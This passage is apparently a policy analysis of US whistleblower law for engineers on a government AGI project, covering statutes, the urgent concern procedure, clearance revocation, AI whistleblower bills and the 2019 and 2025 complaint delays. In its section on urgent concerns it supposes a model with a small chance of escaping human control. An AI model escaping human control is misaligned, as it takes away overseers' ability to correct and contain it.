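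An engineer who suffers retaliation can complain to the Office of Special Counsel. If the office hasn't acted within 120 days, the engineer can go to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employment disputes and can order reinstatement, back pay and damages. The engineer can then appeal to a federal court but doesn't get a jury trial.

The act excludes the FBI, the CIA, the NSA and several other intelligence agencies. The president can also exclude any unit whose principal function is foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, as long as the decision comes before the reprisal. A unit that built AGI probably wouldn't fit that description, but one that used AGI mainly to spy on rival programs might. The act also excludes certain policy-making positions, and in January 2025 Trump ordered agencies to move more career staff into a category of such positions. Senior people on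 an AGI project could easily be placed in it.

Wagner (2026), in *Bill would let federal whistleblowers sue if disciplined over violating NDAs*, reported in September that the Trump administration was considering drastically expanding agencies' use of secrecy agreements with federal employees. Virginia Democrats responded with a bill that would let whistleblowers sue if an agency disciplined them for breaking one.

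### Intelligence employees and contractors

An engineer employed by the NSA would rely on a 2014 statute, 50 U.S.C. § 3234. It covers roughly the same kinds of wrongdoing but protects only reports made to supervisors, the agency head, an inspector general, the director of national intelligence, or the congressional intelligence committees or their members. The disclosure must also be lawful. The executive branch has long maintained that employees need permission before giving classified information to Congress, and many lawmakers disagree, so going directly to a committee carries some risk even though the statute lists the committees as recipients.

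The remedy for reprisal is weaker than the one other federal employees have. Congress left enforcement to the president, and under current procedures an inspector general investigates the alleged reprisal. The employee can then ask a panel of three inspectors general to review the case, but the panel can only recommend a remedy to the agency head. The employee can't sue under the statute.

Congress extended these protections to intelligence contractors' employees in January 2018. These employees can report to the same recipients and also rely on the president to enforce the protections. This matters for an AGI project because the people who train the models would probably keep working for their companies. The stronger laws for other contractors' employees don't cover work for intelligence agencies, so an engineer at an AI company could lose the right to a jury trial if their employer moved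 them from an Army contract to an NSA one.

### Defense contractors

The statute for most Pentagon contractors is 10 U.S.C. § 4701. Under it, an engineer can report to any member of Congress, a representative of a congressional committee, an inspector general, the Government Accountability Office (which audits federal programs for Congress), a federal official who oversees the contract, law enforcement, a court or grand jury, or a company manager responsible for dealing with misconduct.

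The list is broad, but most of the wrongdoing it covers has to relate to a defense contract or grant, or to defense funds. An official who used the model against political opponents may have broken a law unrelated to procurement. The engineer would have to argue that using a system built under a Pentagon contract in this way was an abuse of authority relating to that contract. A court might well agree, but a federal employee wouldn't have to make that argument.

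The engineer has three years to complain to the Pentagon's inspector general, who normally has 180 days to investigate. If the department denies relief, or 210 days pass without a decision, the engineer can sue in federal court and ask for a jury. But the law gives no right to disclose classified information beyond what other laws allow. It is unclear whether the law covers people working under the Pentagon's "other transaction" agreements, which are neither ordinary procurement contracts nor grants.

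Another weakness is that current law forbids a company to retaliate at an official's request, but makes an exception if the request is a mandatory directive within the official's authority. This exception is especially worrying where the government itself is the wrongdoer. Congress may soon close the gap. The Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act (S. 4631), which the Senate passed in May, would establish that no executive branch official has authority to request a reprisal, and would let the head of the agency propose discipline for one who does (Congress.wiki, 2026).

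S. 4631 would also delete the exclusions for intelligence work from both main contractor statutes. The National Whistleblower Center's *House Passes Strong Whistleblower Protections for Government Contractors* (2026) interprets this change, and a matching one in a House bill, as ending the exemption for intelligence contractors. If courts agreed, those contractors' employees could take their cases to a jury, although the government could still ask the judge to exclude secret evidence.

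The bill would protect people who refuse orders as well as people who report them. The Senate's text covers a refusal only if the order "would require" the person to break a law, rule or regulation related to a contract or grant. People who report need only a reasonable belief, but the clause on refusals doesn't include that standard. An engineer who refused to train a model to obey one official might therefore not be protected if they turned out to be wrong about the law.

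The House passed its own version, H.R. 5578, in July. On November 30 it debated S. 4631 but postponed the vote after a member objected that too few lawmakers were present, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026). Newsroom America's *House Returns Tuesday to Take Up Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026) reported that the vote was scheduled for the following day. The House was considering an amended text, so the Senate would have to approve the changes before the bill could go to the president.

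### Energy Department contractors

If Harris and Harris are right that the Energy Department would be the most likely owner of an AGI project, its rules for contractors may matter most. Employees of the national laboratories are covered by 41 U.S.C. § 4712, the civilian counterpart of the defense contractor law, which protects reports to similar recipients and provides the same route to a jury. The department's own program, 10 CFR Part 708, also lets a contractor's employee report to department officials, members of Congress or their employer. An employee who suffers retaliation has 90 days to file a complaint, and a hearing officer in the department can order reinstatement and back pay.

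Under 42 U.S.C. § 7239, which Congress passed in 1999, the Energy Department must protect employees and contractors in its defense activities who disclose "classified or other information" to recipients including its inspector general, the FBI, and members and appropriately cleared staff of the congressional committees with primary responsibility for the subject. To be protected, the employee or contractor must follow security guidance and reasonably believe they have direct and specific evidence of illegality, gross mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority or a false statement to Congress.

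This statute would fit the engineer's log well because it names people in Congress who can receive classified evidence and doesn't require the engineer to ask the agency head first. But it covers only defense activities, so the department's lawyers could argue that a project to build general AI for science falls outside it. It also doesn't list dangers to public safety, so someone worried about a reckless but legal training run would need one of the other laws.

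### Service members

A service member assigned to the project would use the Military Whistleblower Protection Act, 10 U.S.C. § 1034. The act bars anyone from restricting a service member's lawful communications with a member of Congress or an inspector general, though other rules again determine whether sharing classified material is lawful. It also protects reports to the chain of command and to military investigators about illegality, gross mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority or a substantial and specific danger.

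When a service member faces a reprisal, an inspector general investigates and the head of the service decides what to do about it. The service member can ask a board to correct a bad evaluation or a blocked promotion, then appeal to the secretary of defense. They can't sue for damages, largely because military discipline requires that commanders be able to reassign people quickly without defending every decision to a jury. This leaves service members poorly protected if they accused the secretary, who would also decide their appeal.

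### Employees of private AI companies

Before any government takeover, no general federal whistleblower law protects an engineer at an AI company. Federal statutes protect reports about particular subjects, such as shareholder fraud at publicly traded companies, and state laws protect some other reports. California's Labor Code, for example, protects employees who tell the government or a supervisor about something they reasonably believe violates the law.

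Many of the dangers that worry AI researchers aren't illegal. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this complaint in an open letter in June 2024, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). One signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing OpenAI's exit agreement. Retaliation is also hard to prove. In January OpenAI fired a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the firing was unrelated and alleged misconduct, which she denies.

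The table summarizes the main rules for each type of worker.

| Worker | Main law | Authorized recipients | Wrongdoing covered | Remedy | Main exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary federal employee | Whistleblower Protection Act, 5 U.S.C. § 2302 | Nearly anyone if unclassified; otherwise inspectors general, Special Counsel, designated officials and sometimes Congress | Illegality, gross mismanagement or waste, abuse of authority, substantial and specific danger | Merit Systems Protection Board, then an appeals court | Intelligence agencies, the FBI and some policy positions |
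| Intelligence employee | 50 U.S.C. § 3234 | Supervisors, agency head, inspectors general, director of national intelligence, intelligence committees | Similar to the above | Investigation and decision within the executive branch | No lawsuit; no protection for reports to other recipients |
| Intelligence contractor | The same statute, as extended in 2018 | The same | The same | The same | Ordinary contractor laws don't apply |
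| Defense contractor | 10 U.S.C. § 4701 | Congress, inspectors general, auditors, contract officials, law enforcement, courts, responsible managers | Serious wrongdoing tied to defense contracts or funds; substantial and specific danger | Inspector general, then a jury trial | Intelligence work; no new right to disclose secrets |
| Energy Department contractor | 41 U.S.C. § 4712; 10 CFR Part 708; 42 U.S.C. § 7239 | Similar to defense contractors; for secrets, certain committees, the FBI and the inspector general | Serious wrongdoing; danger under the first two | Department hearing or a jury trial, depending on the law | The law on classified reports covers only defense activities |
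| Service member | 10 U.S.C. § 1034 | Congress, inspectors general, chain of command, military investigators | Illegality, gross mismanagement or waste, abuse of authority, substantial and specific danger | Investigation, service secretary, records board | No suit for damages; unlawful disclosures |
| Private AI employee | State law, including California's SB 53 | Depends on the state; often regulators and supervisors | Mostly illegality; some catastrophic risks in California | State court | Many legal but dangerous decisions; classified information |

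### The urgent concern procedure

Intelligence employees and contractors have a formal route for taking classified complaints to Congress. Congress created it in 1998, and the main version is now 5 U.S.C. § 416. An "urgent concern" can be any of three things:

- A serious or flagrant problem, abuse, violation of law or executive order, or deficiency in the funding, administration or operation of a federal intelligence activity. It must be a matter of national security and not a difference of opinion about public policy.
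- A false statement to Congress, or a willful withholding of information from it, on an important fact about an intelligence activity.
- A reprisal, or a threat of one, for reporting an urgent concern.

The procedure then works as follows:

1. The employee gives the complaint to the inspector general. If it goes to the inspector general's designee instead, the designee has seven days to pass it on, according to the statute's text on GovInfo.
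2. The inspector general has 14 calendar days to decide whether the complaint appears credible and, if so, sends it to the agency head.
3. The agency head has seven calendar days to forward it to the House and Senate intelligence committees, with any comments.
4. If the inspector general doesn't find the complaint credible, or doesn't send it on accurately, the employee can contact the committees directly. The employee must first give the agency head a statement, through the inspector general, and get directions on making contact securely.

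A complaint that an inspector general received on March 1 should therefore reach the committees by March 22. PolicyRisk's *Title 5, §416* adds that the inspector general must tell the employee about each action within three days, and that no court can review these decisions. Three weeks is quick for a government investigation, but long enough that an official could do a lot with a powerful model.

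An amendment quoted by CounselStack now gives the inspector general "sole authority" within the executive branch to decide whether a complaint is an urgent concern. An agency head therefore can't legally block a complaint by asking a more sympathetic lawyer to define the term, although complaints have sometimes been delayed or obstructed.

The agency head handles the complaint even if it accuses the agency head. By law, an agency head who finds that they have a conflict of interest returns the complaint to the inspector general, who sends it to the director of national intelligence and, if the agency is part of the Pentagon, also to the secretary of defense. But the agency head decides whether the conflict exists, and the substitute recipients could also be involved in the alleged wrongdoing.

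According to PolicyRisk's summary, sharing classified information with an inspector general counts as authorized if it follows the proper security rules, even if the person sharing it lacked clearance. This gives some reassurance to an employee who stumbles on a file outside their own compartment and wants to report it. They must still handle and store the material properly, so they couldn't email it from a home computer.

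### Whether AI misuse fits the definition

Misuse inside an intelligence agency fits easily. Suppose an NSA official uses the model to search Americans' private messages without legal authority. That is an abuse or violation of law in the operation of an intelligence activity, and it concerns national security. Because the surveillance is illegal, it isn't just a difference of opinion, even though the official could call it a policy choice.

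The same conduct in an Energy Department project might not qualify. Most of the department's staff don't work in intelligence, and training a general model isn't obviously an intelligence activity. An engineer there could argue that searching private messages is intelligence work no matter who does it, but an inspector general could reasonably reject that. The engineer might also work in an agency or unit whose staff can't use the procedure.

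If a president tried to weaken protection by declaring the project an intelligence unit, its staff would lose coverage under the Whistleblower Protection Act and access to its appeals board, but they would gain this formal path to the intelligence committees. The text on GovInfo extends the procedure to employees and contractors of any unit that the president has found to have foreign intelligence or counterintelligence as its principal function.

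An uncertain catastrophic risk is harder to classify. Suppose an engineer on an intelligence project thinks the next model has a five percent chance of escaping human control. The definition covers a "serious" problem or deficiency and sets no minimum probability, so weak safeguards against an escape could qualify. But the project's leaders might accept that estimate and decide that the risk of letting China win is greater. They could then describe the complaint, with some justification, as a disagreement over policy.

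The engineer has a stronger case if someone has broken a rule or misled Congress. If the project skipped a required safety test, the complaint would concern a specific failure, and nobody would have to decide whether the five percent estimate is right. If an official told the intelligence committees that the model had passed a test it had failed, the complaint would fit the second category almost exactly. The procedure is therefore much better at handling complaints that someone hid a risk than complaints about an open decision to take one.

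### Substantial and specific danger

Most whistleblower laws for government work cover dangers to public health or safety, but only if the danger is "substantial and specific". The federal appeals court that hears many whistleblower cases explained the test in 2008, in the case of Teresa Chambers, whom the government had fired as chief of the U.S. Park Police after she told *The Washington Post* about staff shortages that she thought endangered the public. The court said judges should consider how likely the harm is, how soon it may happen and how serious it would be. A danger that could cause harm only under "speculative or improbable" conditions doesn't qualify.

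Those factors can favor a smaller danger over a much larger one from AI. A 90 percent chance that a faulty power system will kill 20 people next month means 18 expected deaths (0.9 × 20), while a two percent chance that a model due next year will kill a million means 20,000 (0.02 × 1,000,000). The first danger should pass because it is likely, close and easy to describe. The second might fail as too speculative, though its expected death toll is more than a thousand times higher. The engineer's lawyer could rely on the severity of the harm, but a judge might give more weight to the other two factors.

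The test is sensible because if judges looked only at expected deaths, an employee could turn almost any worry into a protected disclosure by imagining a large enough disaster. Probabilities for unprecedented events are also mostly guesses, and AI experts disagree enormously about them. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore thinks people working on a government AGI project might struggle to prove a substantial and specific danger.

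Hastings-Woodhouse reports an alternative, from an earlier proposal on AI whistleblowing, that would protect someone with a "reasonable belief" that disclosure would reduce the probability of a catastrophic incident. Calling this a "reasonable belief" standard is a little misleading, because current laws already use one. They require the employee to reasonably believe that the information shows a substantial and specific danger, whereas the proposal would require a belief about what disclosing it would achieve.

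This would help the engineer with the two percent estimate, who could point to a failed test and explain why telling an inspector general might prevent a disaster. But the proposal as described sets no minimum reduction. Someone who believed a report would lower the probability of disaster from 2 percent to 1.99 percent would qualify, and a government lawyer would object that this protects nearly every safety complaint. The objection is much stronger for disclosures to the press than for confidential reports to an inspector general, where a mistaken complaint takes up some investigators' time.

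The change would do less to protect reports of misuse. Illegal surveillance of judges may be a grave abuse without making a catastrophe more likely, so the engineer would still need protection for reporting illegality and abuse of authority.

### Losing a clearance

An agency can obey all these laws on firing and demotion and still end someone's career by taking away their clearance. *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) is the main obstacle to challenging this in court. The Navy denied Thomas Egan a clearance because of his criminal record and past drinking problems, then fired him from a submarine repair facility because his job required one. The Supreme Court ruled, five to three, that the Merit Systems Protection Board couldn't review the reasons for denying the clearance.

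The board can still check whether the job required a clearance, whether the agency followed its procedures, and sometimes whether it could have transferred the employee, but it can't decide whether the employee was a security risk. Although Egan wasn't a whistleblower, in 2000 an appeals court applied the rule to a State Department employee who said the department had suspended his clearance in retaliation for whistleblowing, so the board couldn't hear his claim either.

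The Court's worry was reasonable, because judges and employment boards know little about espionage, and leaving a risky person in place could be disastrous. But the rule gives a dishonest manager a way around ordinary whistleblower law. A manager who fires an engineer over a complaint risks a hearing about motive, but if the manager instead persuades the security office that the engineer has become unreliable, the judge or board may never consider the motive.

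Congress responded in 2014 with a provision now at 50 U.S.C. § 3341(j), building on a directive President Obama issued in 2012. The provision forbids officials to deny or revoke a clearance because of a protected disclosure, and later amendments extended it to contractors' employees. An employee can appeal within the agency and then ask the intelligence community's inspector general for an outside review panel. If the claim succeeds, the agency can restore the clearance and pay compensation.

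The 2014 provision is an improvement because someone outside the employee's chain of command can now examine the motive. But the final decision stays inside the executive branch, and the employee still has no right to take the question to court. The employee may also be out of work for months or years during the appeal, in a field where knowledge can become outdated within a few months.

A manager may not need to change the engineer's clearance to cut off their access to the logs. The manager could remove the engineer from one compartment because the engineer's task there had ended. The engineer would keep the same clearance and salary, and a reviewer might not treat a judgment about need to know as a decision about a clearance.

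### New laws for AI employees

The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act is still a bill. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced it in May 2025, and it went to the Senate committee that handles labor. Twenty-two groups have written to that committee's chairman in support, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, but PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* listed no further activity on the bill as of this summer. In August, Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to improve and pass it. Unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

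The U.S. Senate text of the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* protects reports about AI security flaws that could allow theft, and about "AI violations", which include any violation of federal law "related to or committed during" the development, deployment or use of AI. The violator doesn't have to be the employer, so an engineer at an AI company could report a federal official who used the company's model illegally. Recipients include regulators, law enforcement, any member of Congress and the engineer's own managers.

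An employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department and could sue if it made no final decision within 180 days. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay, and employers couldn't use arbitration agreements to keep cases out of court. This would be a large improvement for private employees over the current patchwork of protections.

An AI violation also includes a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) argue that under this wording the employee must prove both the danger and the inadequate response, while the employer can cite any token response as a defense. They want Congress to delete the phrase, protect outside evaluators who test a company's models, and forbid retaliation through an employee's visa.

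The bill offers little to people doing classified work. It has no provision on classified information and protects only a "lawful act", so sending a classified log to an uncleared congressional aide wouldn't qualify. It could protect a contractor's employee who made an unclassified report, or a classified one that another law allowed. It probably wouldn't cover federal employees, because it defines an employer as a "person" engaged in commerce, and courts usually presume that "person" excludes the federal government.

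California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It bars developers of the most powerful models from retaliating against certain employees who report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague. Larger developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give employees who use it monthly updates on their reports. An employee who wins in court can get an order stopping the retaliation and recover legal fees.

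SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so a systems administrator who saw the log might have only the general Labor Code's protections. The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Compiling files on political opponents would not meet the second condition, because the act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

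SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes risks from the "lawful activity of the federal government." An engineer who feared a dangerous but legal government training run couldn't rely on the act's catastrophic-risk provisions. A state also can't authorize anyone to reveal federal secrets. If the Pentagon classified a model's test results, an engineer in San Francisco who sent them to California's attorney general could face prosecution under the Espionage Act, and SB 53 would be no defense.

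## How official complaints have been delayed or blocked

Under the urgent concern procedure, a credible complaint should reach Congress within three weeks. In the two best-known cases it took 44 days and 257 days. Both complaints went to the inspector general of the intelligence community, who covers 18 intelligence agencies and reports to the director of national intelligence (DNI). Both times the inspector general met the 14-day deadline, and the delay came afterwards, in the DNI's office.

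### The Ukraine complaint of 2019

On August 12, 2019, an intelligence employee complained to the inspector general, Michael Atkinson, about a phone call between President Trump and Ukraine's president. The employee hadn't heard the call, but White House officials had described it as an attempt to get help with Trump's re-election campaign. Atkinson noted signs of "an arguable political bias" in the employee but found the complaint credible and urgent. On August 26, the last day allowed, he sent it to the acting DNI, Joseph Maguire.

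Maguire had until September 2 to forward the complaint to the intelligence committees. His office asked the Justice Department whether he had to, and on September 3 the department's lawyers said no. They gave their reasons in the Office of Legal Counsel's *"Urgent Concern" Determination by the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* (2019). At the time, the law covered serious problems in an "intelligence activity" under the DNI's authority. The lawyers argued that a president's diplomatic call is not an intelligence activity, and that the president and White House staff are not part of the intelligence community. Atkinson had reasoned that the complaint qualified because the DNI helps protect elections from foreign interference. The lawyers answered that an inspector general's job is to "watch the watchers", not to investigate foreign threats. The possible crime was referred to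 the department's Criminal Division instead of to Congress.

This reading of the statute meant that lawyers working for the president's attorney general had decided whether Congress would see a complaint about the president. The reading was defensible, but Atkinson disputed it, and in October the Office of Legal Counsel (2019) defended it again in a letter to him and other inspectors general.

The committees learned of the complaint on September 9, when Atkinson wrote to them that it existed but did not reveal its contents. They received the complaint on September 25, after two weeks of press reports and political pressure. The Justice Department released an unclassified version of its opinion the same day (Schulz, 2019, *OLC Issues an Opinion About the "Urgent Concern" Determination*). The House later impeached Trump, and the Senate acquitted him.

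Congress has since partly closed this gap by dropping the law's reference to the DNI's authority and leaving the decision to the inspector general. But a complaint must still concern an intelligence activity. If a White House aide used an AGI project's model to help a campaign, a lawyer could argue, much as in 2019, that this was politics rather than intelligence.

### The complaint about Tulsi Gabbard

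The 2025 complaint stalled at a different step, on the route for complaints that the inspector general does not find credible. An intelligence employee alleged that, for political purposes, someone had restricted a highly classified intelligence report and an agency's lawyers had failed to report a possible crime to the Justice Department. The Associated Press (2026) reported that the first allegation was against Tulsi Gabbard, then the DNI.

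The employee's lawyers give the dates in Whistleblower Aid's *Response to February 7, 2026 Correspondence Received February 9, 2026* (2026). Their client filed a single page in mid-April 2025 and completed the complaint on May 21. On June 4 the acting inspector general, Tamara Johnson, decided that the allegations would be an urgent concern if true, but she couldn't tell whether they were credible. The employee chose to go directly to the intelligence committees, and on June 6 asked for the security guidance that the Director of National Intelligence must give before an employee can do so.

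Three days later, after receiving new evidence, Johnson found that the allegation about the restricted report did not appear credible. She still could not assess the other allegation. The lawyers say nobody told their client about this second finding until February 2026.

Johnson's office asked Gabbard's office for the guidance at least once a month, without success. *Whistleblower complaint centers on sharing of classified intelligence* (Bertrand, 2026) reported that Christopher Fox, who became inspector general in October, raised the matter with Gabbard in December. She told him she had been unaware of it and promised guidance as soon as practicable. Gabbard gave final approval on January 30, according to the Washington Examiner's *Complaint against Gabbard alleges DNI withheld classified info for 'political purposes'*. The first lawmakers read the complaint on February 2, the day *The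 Wall Street Journal* revealed the dispute. Only the Gang of Eight (the party leaders in both chambers and the senior members of the two intelligence committees) was to receive copies, which they had to return.

| Stage | Time allowed | 2019 complaint | 2025 complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee files | | August 12 | May 21 (completed) |
| Inspector general decides | 14 days | August 26 | June 4 |
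| Complaint reaches Congress | 7 days if credible; otherwise no deadline | September 25 | From February 2, 2026 |
| Total | 21 days if credible | 44 days | 257 days |

Gabbard's office denied delaying the complaint and blamed the 2025 government shutdown and a long legal review of the classified details. Gabbard argued that she had no legal duty to rush because neither inspector general had found the complaint credible, according to The Washington Times (2026). Her general counsel added that the law sets no deadline for security guidance, and that the employee had caused the problem by putting highly classified intelligence on the intake form. The employee's lawyers replied that the first page contained no compartmented information and that the inspector general's investigators had asked for the rest.

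*Republicans reject complaint about Gabbard as Democrats question time it took* (Klepper, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the law required delivery of the complaint within 21 days. Warner was probably wrong, because the 21-day limit applies only to complaints that an inspector general finds credible. Even Whistleblower Aid conceded that Gabbard's counsel might be "technically correct" that no deadline applied. But secrecy doesn't explain the eight-month delay very well, since Gabbard approved delivery within two months of talking to Fox.

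The complaint may have been wrong. The Republican chairmen of both intelligence committees rejected it, and Fox wrote that he would probably not have called it an urgent concern. Outsiders can't judge its merits, and even the Gang of Eight saw only a heavily redacted copy. In a February 24 letter published by Senator Warner's office (2026), Warner and Representative Jim Himes said Gabbard's office had cited executive privilege in refusing to show them the underlying intelligence report. They also said the employee still had no guidance on how to meet the committees.

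### When the agency head is the subject

Gabbard controlled the timing of a complaint about her own conduct and had influence over the office that judged it. On May 9, 2025, after the employee's first filing but before the complaint was complete, she placed an adviser, Dennis Kirk, in the inspector general's office while he continued to report to her. Her spokeswoman said Kirk had found "overwhelming and intentional politicization" there. Nothing public shows that Kirk handled the complaint, but an employee who knew about his appointment might have hesitated to file a complaint.

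The law gives every Director of National Intelligence (DNI) some influence over the inspector general's investigations. The U.S. Code's *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* places the inspector general under the DNI's general supervision. The DNI can stop an investigation to protect vital national security interests, but must explain why to the congressional intelligence committees within seven days. The inspector general also can't subpoena an intelligence agency.

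The Intelligence Community Inspector General has a legal right of direct access to records, and agencies can't refuse merely because the records are in a compartment. But in practice the office can't open most of them itself. Its *Semiannual Report* (2026) says investigators often have to request records from units that may be led by the people under investigation, "creating opportunities for concealment or obstruction". On an AGI project, the people who control the usage logs could be the ones under investigation.

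### Evidence too secret to deliver

Fox told Congress that the intelligence behind the 2025 complaint was the most sensitive his office had ever received in an urgent concern. The agency that produced it would normally have described it only orally and only to the Gang of Eight. Only one earlier urgent concern, in 2020, had to be delivered by hand.

Secrecy also limited the help the employee could get. In Whistleblower Aid's *Notice of Intent to Contact Congressional Intelligence Committees* (2026), the employee's lawyer, Andrew Bakaj, said he was eligible for Top Secret access and asked Gabbard to grant him the access he needed to see the full complaint. He therefore needed permission from the person his client had accused.

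Complaints about a secret AGI project would often raise the same problem, because the evidence might reveal what the model can do or whom the government is watching. Leaving compartmented details off the first page, as this employee reportedly did, makes a complaint easier to pass on but less convincing, and the inspector general has only two weeks to decide whether it is credible.

### Dismissing inspectors general

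In April 2020, two months after his acquittal, Trump told Congress he was dismissing Atkinson. The law required 30 days' notice, but Trump put him on leave immediately. Congress later limited that use of leave and required presidents to give "detailed and case-specific reasons" for a removal.

Despite the stronger rules, Trump dismissed about 17 more inspectors general on January 24, 2025, without the required notice. They included those at the Pentagon and the Energy Department, two of the agencies most likely to host an AGI project. In September 2025, federal judge Ana Reyes ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but didn't reinstate anyone, because Trump could give notice and dismiss them again 30 days later.

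Atkinson's critics thought he had interpreted the law too broadly so that it would cover the president, and the Justice Department agreed with them about the definition. A president can also reasonably want to replace an official he no longer trusts. But the next inspector general to receive a complaint about a president will know that Atkinson lost his job and that the criticism continued afterward. In April 2026, Gabbard's office published a press release about him titled *DNI Tulsi Gabbard Exposes Conspiracy Used By Congress To Impeach President Trump*.

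### How many complaints get through

The inspector general of the intelligence community publishes figures every six months. The table compares those for two winters, taken from the *Semiannual Report* (2025) and the one Fox issued a year later.

| | October 2024 to March 2025 | October 2025 to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline complaints of all kinds | 169 | 318 |
| Submitted as urgent concerns | 3 | 7 |
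| Judged urgent and credible | 0 | 0 |
| Judged urgent but not credible | 2 | 0 |
| Judged not urgent | 0 | 3 |
| No decision (ineligible, withdrawn, still open or filed by mistake) | 1 | 4 |
| Sent to Congress | 2 | 0 |

The complaint about Gabbard isn't in the table, even though it reached Congress in February 2026, because the employee filed it between the two periods.

The numbers are too small to show a trend, but the reasons behind the three "not urgent" decisions are worrying. An employee can still take an urgent complaint to Congress if the inspector general doubts its credibility, but a finding that it isn't urgent ends the procedure. One of the three was a workplace grievance that clearly didn't belong in this procedure. Fox rejected the other two largely because the evidence was weak, which sounds more like a judgment about credibility than about urgency. By calling them "not urgent",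 he prevented the employees from using the route to Congress that the employee in the Gabbard case had used.

One of those two complaints alleged that an official had told a subordinate to spy on Americans illegally. Fox found that no spying had taken place and that witnesses contradicted the account, so Congress may have had little to review. The other alleged that intelligence employees had abused their authority. Fox noted that the complainant had no firsthand knowledge of the officials' intent and was mostly speculating about it. After the 14 days, his office received more evidence and said it might look again.

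Like the second complainant, an engineer on a compartmented AGI project could often see what an official did but not why. An inspector general who requires proof of intent before calling a complaint urgent will turn away many people who have seen only part of the misuse.

Two other complainants were ineligible. One had accused a defense contractor of using Top Secret information in products it sold to foreign militaries. The complainant's employer did not count as part of the intelligence community or as one of its contractors, so Fox's office referred the matter to the Pentagon's inspector general and two law enforcement agencies. An engineer at an AI company that worked only for parts of the Pentagon outside the intelligence community could be ruled ineligible for the same reason.

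### Proving retaliation

Fox's office finished six retaliation investigations between October 2025 and March 2026. It found five of the claims unsubstantiated. It partly substantiated the other, in which an employee said managers had twice denied them promotion and hadn't paid them for some of their work.

Retaliation complaints can fail because the claim is weak or because retaliation is hard to prove, so a low success rate doesn't show that retaliation is rare or that investigators ignore it. In a case the office closed a year earlier, a fired employee complained of eight actions by a manager, but five of them had happened before the employee reported anything. Even when a claim is stronger, managers seldom write down that they are punishing someone, and almost any reassignment can have an innocent explanation. In one of the unsubstantiated cases, a contractor's employee had lost access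 to the DNI's computer systems and alleged that officials had also recommended ending the contract. On an AGI project, losing computer access would stop a person from working and from seeing any further misuse.

The investigations are also slow. Four of the six had case numbers from 2023, so those complainants waited roughly two years or longer. The office was still evaluating 28 requests for an outside review panel at the end of March 2026 and had closed only three in six months.

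### A report that worked

Some complaints are handled quickly. In early 2026 someone told the hotline about problems in the DNI's Continuity and Operations Support Office. Continuity offices plan how an agency would keep working through a disaster or attack. Fox's staff inspected the office before the State of the Union address on February 24, when much of the government's leadership would be in one room. The DNI's chief operating officer accepted all nine of their recommendations and fixed several problems before the speech.

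The case was easy in one respect, because managers could act on the report without admitting to a crime. A warning that an AGI project's backup systems didn't work might get an equally good response, but a log showing that the DNI had misused the model would be a much harder test.

In the winter of 2024 to 2025, two complaints reached the congressional intelligence committees even though the inspector general had not found either one credible. The route on which the 2025 complaint was held up can therefore get complaints to Congress when the DNI's office cooperates.

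### The DNI's two jobs

Jay Clayton, the current DNI, also chairs the Super Intelligence Force, which answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026). The official who forwards intelligence employees' urgent concerns to Congress therefore also leads the administration's AI effort.

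An employee might report that officials misused a frontier model under a policy the Force had promoted. If the inspector general found the complaint credible, Clayton could attach comments defending the policy. If the inspector general couldn't determine whether it was credible, Clayton would decide when the employee got security guidance, with no deadline. He would have more reason than a DNI with no role in AI policy to let the complaint wait until the Force had finished its work.

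This is an inference from the law and the Gabbard case. Nothing public suggests that Clayton has received or delayed a complaint about AI. The conflict is partly an old one, because every DNI forwards complaints about agencies they oversee. The Force only makes policy, so few complaints may involve it directly. Many AI workers would use other channels, such as the Energy Department's.

The inference would be weaker still if Clayton handed AI complaints to a deputy with no role on the Force, or issued standing guidance on how employees can reach the committees. The strongest evidence against it would be a record showing that he forwarded an embarrassing AI complaint on time.

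Congress may also make delay riskier. Democrats take control of the House in January and plan to investigate retaliatory firings at the spy agencies, according to The Straits Times' *House Democrats to investigate Trump's handling of US spy agencies* (2026). A committee can subpoena the DNI's staff, which makes it harder to ignore than a monthly reminder from the inspector general. The committee would need to know that a complaint was waiting, but the law lets employees tell Congress that they have filed one, provided they don't reveal its contents.

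## Internal dissent procedures at the State Department, the nuclear regulator and the Energy Department

The urgent concern procedure excludes differences of opinion about public policy, so an engineer who thinks a planned training run is legal but reckless needs another way to object. Several federal agencies have procedures for such disputes, and the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, reviewed six of them in 2020.

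POGO's *Stifling Dissent* distinguishes procedures for reporting a disagreement from procedures for resolving it. Suppose an engineer objects that two days of testing is too little for a new model. Under a reporting procedure, the project's head receives a memo and may reply that the current policy stands. If the procedure is meant to resolve the disagreement, reviewers examine the test records and the project must decide whether two days was enough.

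### The State Department's Dissent Channel

The State Department set up its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War, partly to reduce leaks. Berndt and Holzer, in *The State Department Dissent Channel*, write that the head of an internal forum for younger diplomats objected to the channel's first instructions because they didn't require the department to act on dissents. The department then put one office in charge of distributing and answering dissents, but it still didn't have to resolve them.

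The State Department's *Dissent Channel* (1998), a section of its staff manual, lays out the procedure:

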